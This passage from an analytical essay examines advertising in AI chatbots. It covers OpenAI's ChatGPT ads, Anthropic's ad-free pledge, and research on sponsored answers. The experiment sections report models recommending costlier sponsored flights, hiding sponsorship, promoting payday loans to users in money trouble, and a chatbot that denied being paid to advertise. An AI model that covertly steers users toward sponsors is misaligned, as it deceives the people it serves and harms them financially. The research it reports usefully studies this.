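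Changes to the ads themselves are better evidence for the prediction. OpenAI wrote in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026).

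A sponsored agent could blur the distinction between separate ads and sponsored answers. If it opens in its own labelled space, it is still a separate ad, much like the ones OpenAI imagined in January that users could ask questions. If it replies in the same thread and voice as ChatGPT, it comes close to the smiling therapist in Anthropic's film. Users would then rely far more on the label and the boundary to tell the ad from the answer than they do with a static card for hot sauce. That OpenAI is running a test doesn't show which of these it is building.

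The prediction has so far come true for the audience, the targeting and probably the range of subjects, but not for the answers, which the films were about. OpenAI has restated its commitment to answer independence in nearly the same words with each major expansion, so people would be likely to notice if it later backed away.

### How much ads contribute to access

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much ads can do for access, the aim of OpenAI's first principle. At the pre-holiday run rate of $2 billion, spread over the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, ads bring in

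$2 billion ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ $1.70 per user a year

A year of Go cost $96 at its US launch price of $8 a month, more than fifty times the ad figure. That figure rises only to $2.50 at the Cyber Monday rate.

The average includes subscribers who never see ads and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell ads, so the amount per person who sees ads is somewhat higher. That amount will also vary greatly between countries. OpenAI has to pay for its advertising operation before it can spend any of the revenue on better free service, so not all of the revenue benefits users.

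Both sides can cite the result. Hundreds of millions of people who would never pay $96 can each bring in a dollar or two, which supports Altman's view that ads reach people whom subscriptions don't. But if the average free user costs more than $1.70 a year to serve, investors and paying customers still cover the difference. Even at the holiday run rate, ads would bring in less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026. In its August announcements, OpenAI credited ads with supporting free access but put no figure on any improvement, such as higher message limits, that users received in return.

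A business that earns only $1.70 a year from each user has a lot of room to grow, and its managers will look for ways to earn more. They could match ads better, show them more often or separate them less from the answer. In February, the two companies were really arguing about which of these the managers would choose.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and no advertising business. That is consistent with the ad-free pledge, and anyone who uses Claude can check for sponsored links. Anthropic's promise that advertisers don't influence Claude's responses is as hard for outsiders to verify as OpenAI's similar promise. But Anthropic has the advantage of selling no ads, so no advertiser has a contract to protect.

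Anthropic has kept its pledge, and doing so has probably cost it little. Doubling its first-half revenue gives about $33 billion a year, which understates its later pace if growth continued. ChatGPT's entire ad business, at its Cyber Monday peak, would add less than a tenth to that, and Claude has a much smaller audience. Benedict Evans's objection that refusing ads is easy for a company without a mass consumer product looks stronger after ten months than it did in February.

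The pledge also said Anthropic might consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices, so it wouldn't break a promise by offering neither. But without ads, they are the obvious way for Anthropic to reach people who can't afford $20 a month, and how widely it offers them will show how seriously it takes Altman's complaint that it serves rich people.

Anthropic's interest in shopping features raises a harder problem, because it remains unclear whether the company takes a referral fee on purchases made through Claude. A uniform fee would only give it a reason to encourage buying in general, but a fee that varied between sellers would give it a reason to favor those that paid more, the same conflict as the hotel's commission. OpenAI would face the same problem if it took commissions, and its answer independence principle might not cover them because it is about ads.

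Public shareholders could press Anthropic to drop the pledge, asking why it gives up income that its main competitor has developed in less than a year. Neither the pledge's wording nor Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would stop the directors from giving way. For now the sums are small beside Anthropic's business revenue, and an investor might reasonably worry more about losing corporate customers who chose Claude partly for its reputation. The pressure would grow if sales to businesses slowed or if Claude acquired a large audience that didn't pay. OpenAI is already under similar pressure, and 凤凰网 links its push for ad revenue to a possible share offering of its own.

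A stock market listing would also make the pledge somewhat easier to check. Public companies in the United States publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports, and Anthropic would find it hard to leave substantial income from advertising or commissions out of them. Investors and journalists could then compare its sources of revenue with its promise, which Claude's users cannot do from a conversation.

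## What experiments and surveys show about ads and trust

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it sells sponsored answers, so researchers have to create their own to study. Some have told language models to favour a sponsor and counted how often the models did so. Others have given people a chatbot that includes paid recommendations in its replies, to see whether people notice the recommendations and whether their choices change.

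### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the model to put those airlines first but didn't require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost roughly half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time.

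Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in 28% of trials, less often than its main rivals Gemini 3 Pro (37%), GPT-5.1 (about 50%) and Grok 4.1 Fast (83%).

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation, and 49% of the time to those who seemed worse off. In the audit of real ChatGPT ads, by contrast, the poorer accounts received more ads.

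Wu and colleagues also told the models whose interests to serve, and most shifted their recommendations in the instructed direction. However, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer, while Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it far less often even when told to consider only the company. These failures to follow the instruction support Anthropic's warning that developers can't fully predict how a goal will affect a model's behaviour, and the warning applies to Claude too.

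To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the site's commission. They modelled the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The model's basic readiness to recommend the sponsor is α, while β measures how much it heeds the extra cost to the user and γ how much it heeds the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

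*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the same pattern. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time to a user with $500 and 93% of the time to a user with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by no more than five percentage points at any level of wealth. The model seems to have followed the site's request when the customer could afford the flight, without trying to increase the site's revenue. A model trained to earn ad revenue, which is what worried Anthropic, might respond much more strongly to the commission, but neither team trained one.

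Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiment on twelve models, with sponsored flights at $1,200 to $1,500 and alternatives at $500 to $700. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, including a version of Qwen released in April 2026. These ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The other two were older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which recommended it 45% and 61% of the time. The general finding therefore holds up, but Maier and colleagues did not test Claude, so the evidence for its comparatively low rate still comes from the original experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, which may behave differently.

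The exact percentages are also uncertain because they depend on which language model classified the replies. When Maier and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o mini, the average for the open-weight models rose from 47% to 71% on the same text. A shift that large could substantially change how many models pass 50%.

Another of Wu and colleagues' results depends even more on how replies are classified. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When Claude 4.5 Opus did so, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1, although Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. Maier and colleagues found that classifiers disagreed badly about concealment. On one set of replies, GPT-4o counted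 it in 33% of cases and an open-weight model in 5%. Given that disagreement, the gap between Claude and GPT-5.1 is too small to mean much, but neither model appears to disclose sponsorship reliably.

Claude did not perform best in every test. When a user asked for help with a maths problem and the system prompt encouraged promotion of study services, all the models tried to solve the problem. The GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick generally did only that, while the others, including Claude 4.5 Opus, sometimes also promoted a sponsor.

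The researchers also tested a scenario close to the payday-loan pitch in Anthropic's film, telling models to promote payday lenders and then having a user describe money troubles. In Wu and colleagues' version, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time. In Maier and colleagues' re-examination, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo named a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of certain names and phrases, so a warning against the loan would also have counted. They inspected 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support such a precise figure, but even a 10% overcount would barely change the result.

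These experiments concern sponsored answers, so they don't describe what ChatGPT does with its labelled ads. They do show that an operator can make an ordinary assistant promote products by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, without retraining it. Keeping ChatGPT's answers independent of ads therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI choosing to do so.

The booking-site experiment applies more directly to assistants that other companies build on Claude or GPT. Neither Anthropic's pledge nor OpenAI's principles for ChatGPT cover those assistants. If a travel site's assistant earned commissions from airlines, the only protection for customers would be the model's own tendency not to favor those airlines.

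Customers who suspect a bias can try to counter it in their own prompts. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% among the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. But the request also tells the model to choose by price, which is enough to decide between two flights when one costs twice as much as the other. It would help less with a mattress or a therapist, where the cheapest option may not be the best, and it doesn't help anyone who doesn't know the advice is sponsored.

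### Whether people notice, and what disclosure does

The largest experiment on people, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), tested both points by asking 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a Kindle book that they could receive afterwards. A random fifth of the catalogue was "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

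Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
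| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, and the gap between the chatbot and the search page was not statistically significant. Having the chatbot argue for the sponsored books made a large difference. This is good evidence for distinguishing separate ads from sponsored answers, as OpenAI does. Even the neutral chatbot went further than ChatGPT's ads, because it put paid items at the top of its recommendations without labelling them.

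Salvi and colleagues predicted that a warning and a visible label would weaken the persuasion, but the drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. But they clearly didn't return people's choices to what they were without the sales talk. If OpenAI ever allowed sponsors into its answers, labeling them "Sponsored" would not make the practice harmless.

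Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. Claude had been relatively restrained with the flights, but it gave book buyers no detectable extra protection in this study, where the models were explicitly told to persuade.

The harm done by the persuasion is harder to judge. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so participants who had been persuaded seemed to value their choice about as much as the others did. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group, so some people evidently minded. But the sponsored books were chosen at random and, as a group, were no worse or more expensive than the rest, whereas the sponsored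 flights would have cost the customer hundreds of dollars.

Tang, Sun and colleagues looked more closely at trust in an earlier experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) and published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. They asked 179 people to spend about half an hour using a chatbot for tasks such as planning an event and drafting a cover letter. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. For each model, one group got no ads, one got product mentions included in the answers, and one got the same mentions with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Each of the six groups had 28 to 31 people.

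Between two thirds and seven eighths of those shown ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the advertisers' links were references, which made the answers look better sourced. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked it. More people questioned the chatbot itself. One participant complained, "It LIED to me", because the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

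People who used GPT-4o with hidden ads rated it as more credible and more helpful than people who used it without ads. The "Sponsored" link lowered those ratings. Participants became more hostile once the questionnaire mentioned advertising, and 26 named manipulation as a drawback. Hidden ads didn't improve GPT-3.5's ratings in the same way, perhaps because it inserted them more clumsily.

These comparisons are rough because each group had about 30 people. In slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, Holtz noted that the small sample makes some of the null findings less convincing, and asked whether sponsored search would have produced similar results. In the book experiment, people were just as bad at spotting promotion on a search page as in a chatbot that only changed the order, which partly answers that question. The chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment also advertised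 at every opportunity, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Rarer ads would probably annoy people less and be harder to notice.

Anthropic argued that users may be unable to tell when advice has a commercial motive, and both experiments support this for sponsored answers. Tang and colleagues also found higher ratings for hidden ads, which is a reason not to read too much into the steady trust metrics that OpenAI reported.

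Those metrics may still accurately reflect how people react to separate ads. *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) reports two online experiments with text and image ads above, below, beside and inside a chatbot's answers. Adding ads did not reduce satisfaction or trust. This is the closest experimental support for OpenAI's position, although brief experiments can't show what months of ads would do. People were poor at recognizing ads placed inside answers but had some memory of the brands. The researchers called for stricter disclosure rules for that format.

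The position of an ad also affects how much people like the answer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgments from people comparing versions of 258 conversations that differed only in where the ad appeared. Readers tended to prefer placements where ads were less visible, and labelling an ad as sponsored shifted their preference towards ads at the end of the answer. OpenAI put its ads there from the start. But advertisers want people to see their ads, so a company looking for more revenue has a reason to move them up. The experiment didn't include a version without ads, so it can't show whether readers would rather have none.

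### What people say in surveys

Surveys show more resistance to ads than the experiments do, but few respondents say they would pay to avoid them. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people who use AI answer tools said they would keep using free versions after ads arrived, and only 6%, about 25 people, said they would move to a paid plan. Forrester polled members of its own online panel in the United States, Britain and Canada and did not weight the results to match those countries' populations.

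Forrester ran the poll from 6 to 9 February, and ChatGPT's ads began on the 9th, so almost all respondents were predicting how they would react to ads they hadn't yet seen there. People often misjudge what they will do, and telling a pollster that you would pay doesn't commit you to paying. ChatGPT's weekly audience has since grown by half, which is more consistent with the 83% than with a mass departure, but it doesn't show how many people left because of ads or how many more would have joined without them.

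Larger polls asked about attitudes. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reported an Ipsos survey in which 63% of US adults said ads would make them trust AI search results less. In a poll described by Fortune (2026), nearly half of consumers believed that ads would undermine a chatbot's credibility, while 26% found AI ads helpful. These findings are consistent with Forrester's result, because people can trust a free service less and still use it, as many do with search engines and social networks.

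The Ipsos figure is harder to reconcile with Zhuang and colleagues' finding that ads left trust unchanged. The most likely explanation is that survey respondents had to imagine ads, while participants in the experiment saw them. "Ads in AI search results" could mean a labelled box or a paid recommendation, and respondents who pictured the second had good reason to expect less trustworthy results. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' participants judged advertising in principle more harshly than they judged the answers they had just read.

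A later poll suggests that some of the unease is about data. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* covers 1,000 US adults who were using AI assistants in May 2026. A quarter said they would leave an assistant's memory on but opt out of its use for targeting ads. Zappi sells consumer research to advertisers, and these are again stated attitudes. If users did opt out, OpenAI would have less personal information for choosing ads and would depend more on the current conversation.

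### How people received the commercials

People who posted about the Super Bowl ads on social media responded more favourably to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's, according to Meltwater, a social media tracking company cited by Forrester. Meltwater credited the humour of Anthropic's ads. Posts about OpenAI's ad often criticised the company's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. People who post about AI companies' commercials are a small and unusual part of the Super Bowl audience, and enjoying Anthropic's ads doesn't mean they will switch to Claude.

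A jump in Claude's downloads or use that week could have had causes other than the commercials. Altman's reply had given the campaign days of free publicity before the game, and ChatGPT's first ads appeared the day after it. To measure the commercials' own effect, a researcher would need to compare similar groups of people who had and hadn't seen them.

Forrester's analysts judged Anthropic's storytelling more compelling than OpenAI's promise about answers, but doubted that it would change much. They pointed out that Microsoft had carried ads in what is now Copilot since September 2023, well before the campaign. They also expected Anthropic to follow OpenAI eventually, by attracting users with an ad-free product and adding ads once costs rose. Altman's change of mind shows that this can happen, but it is a loose precedent because Anthropic relies on business customers.
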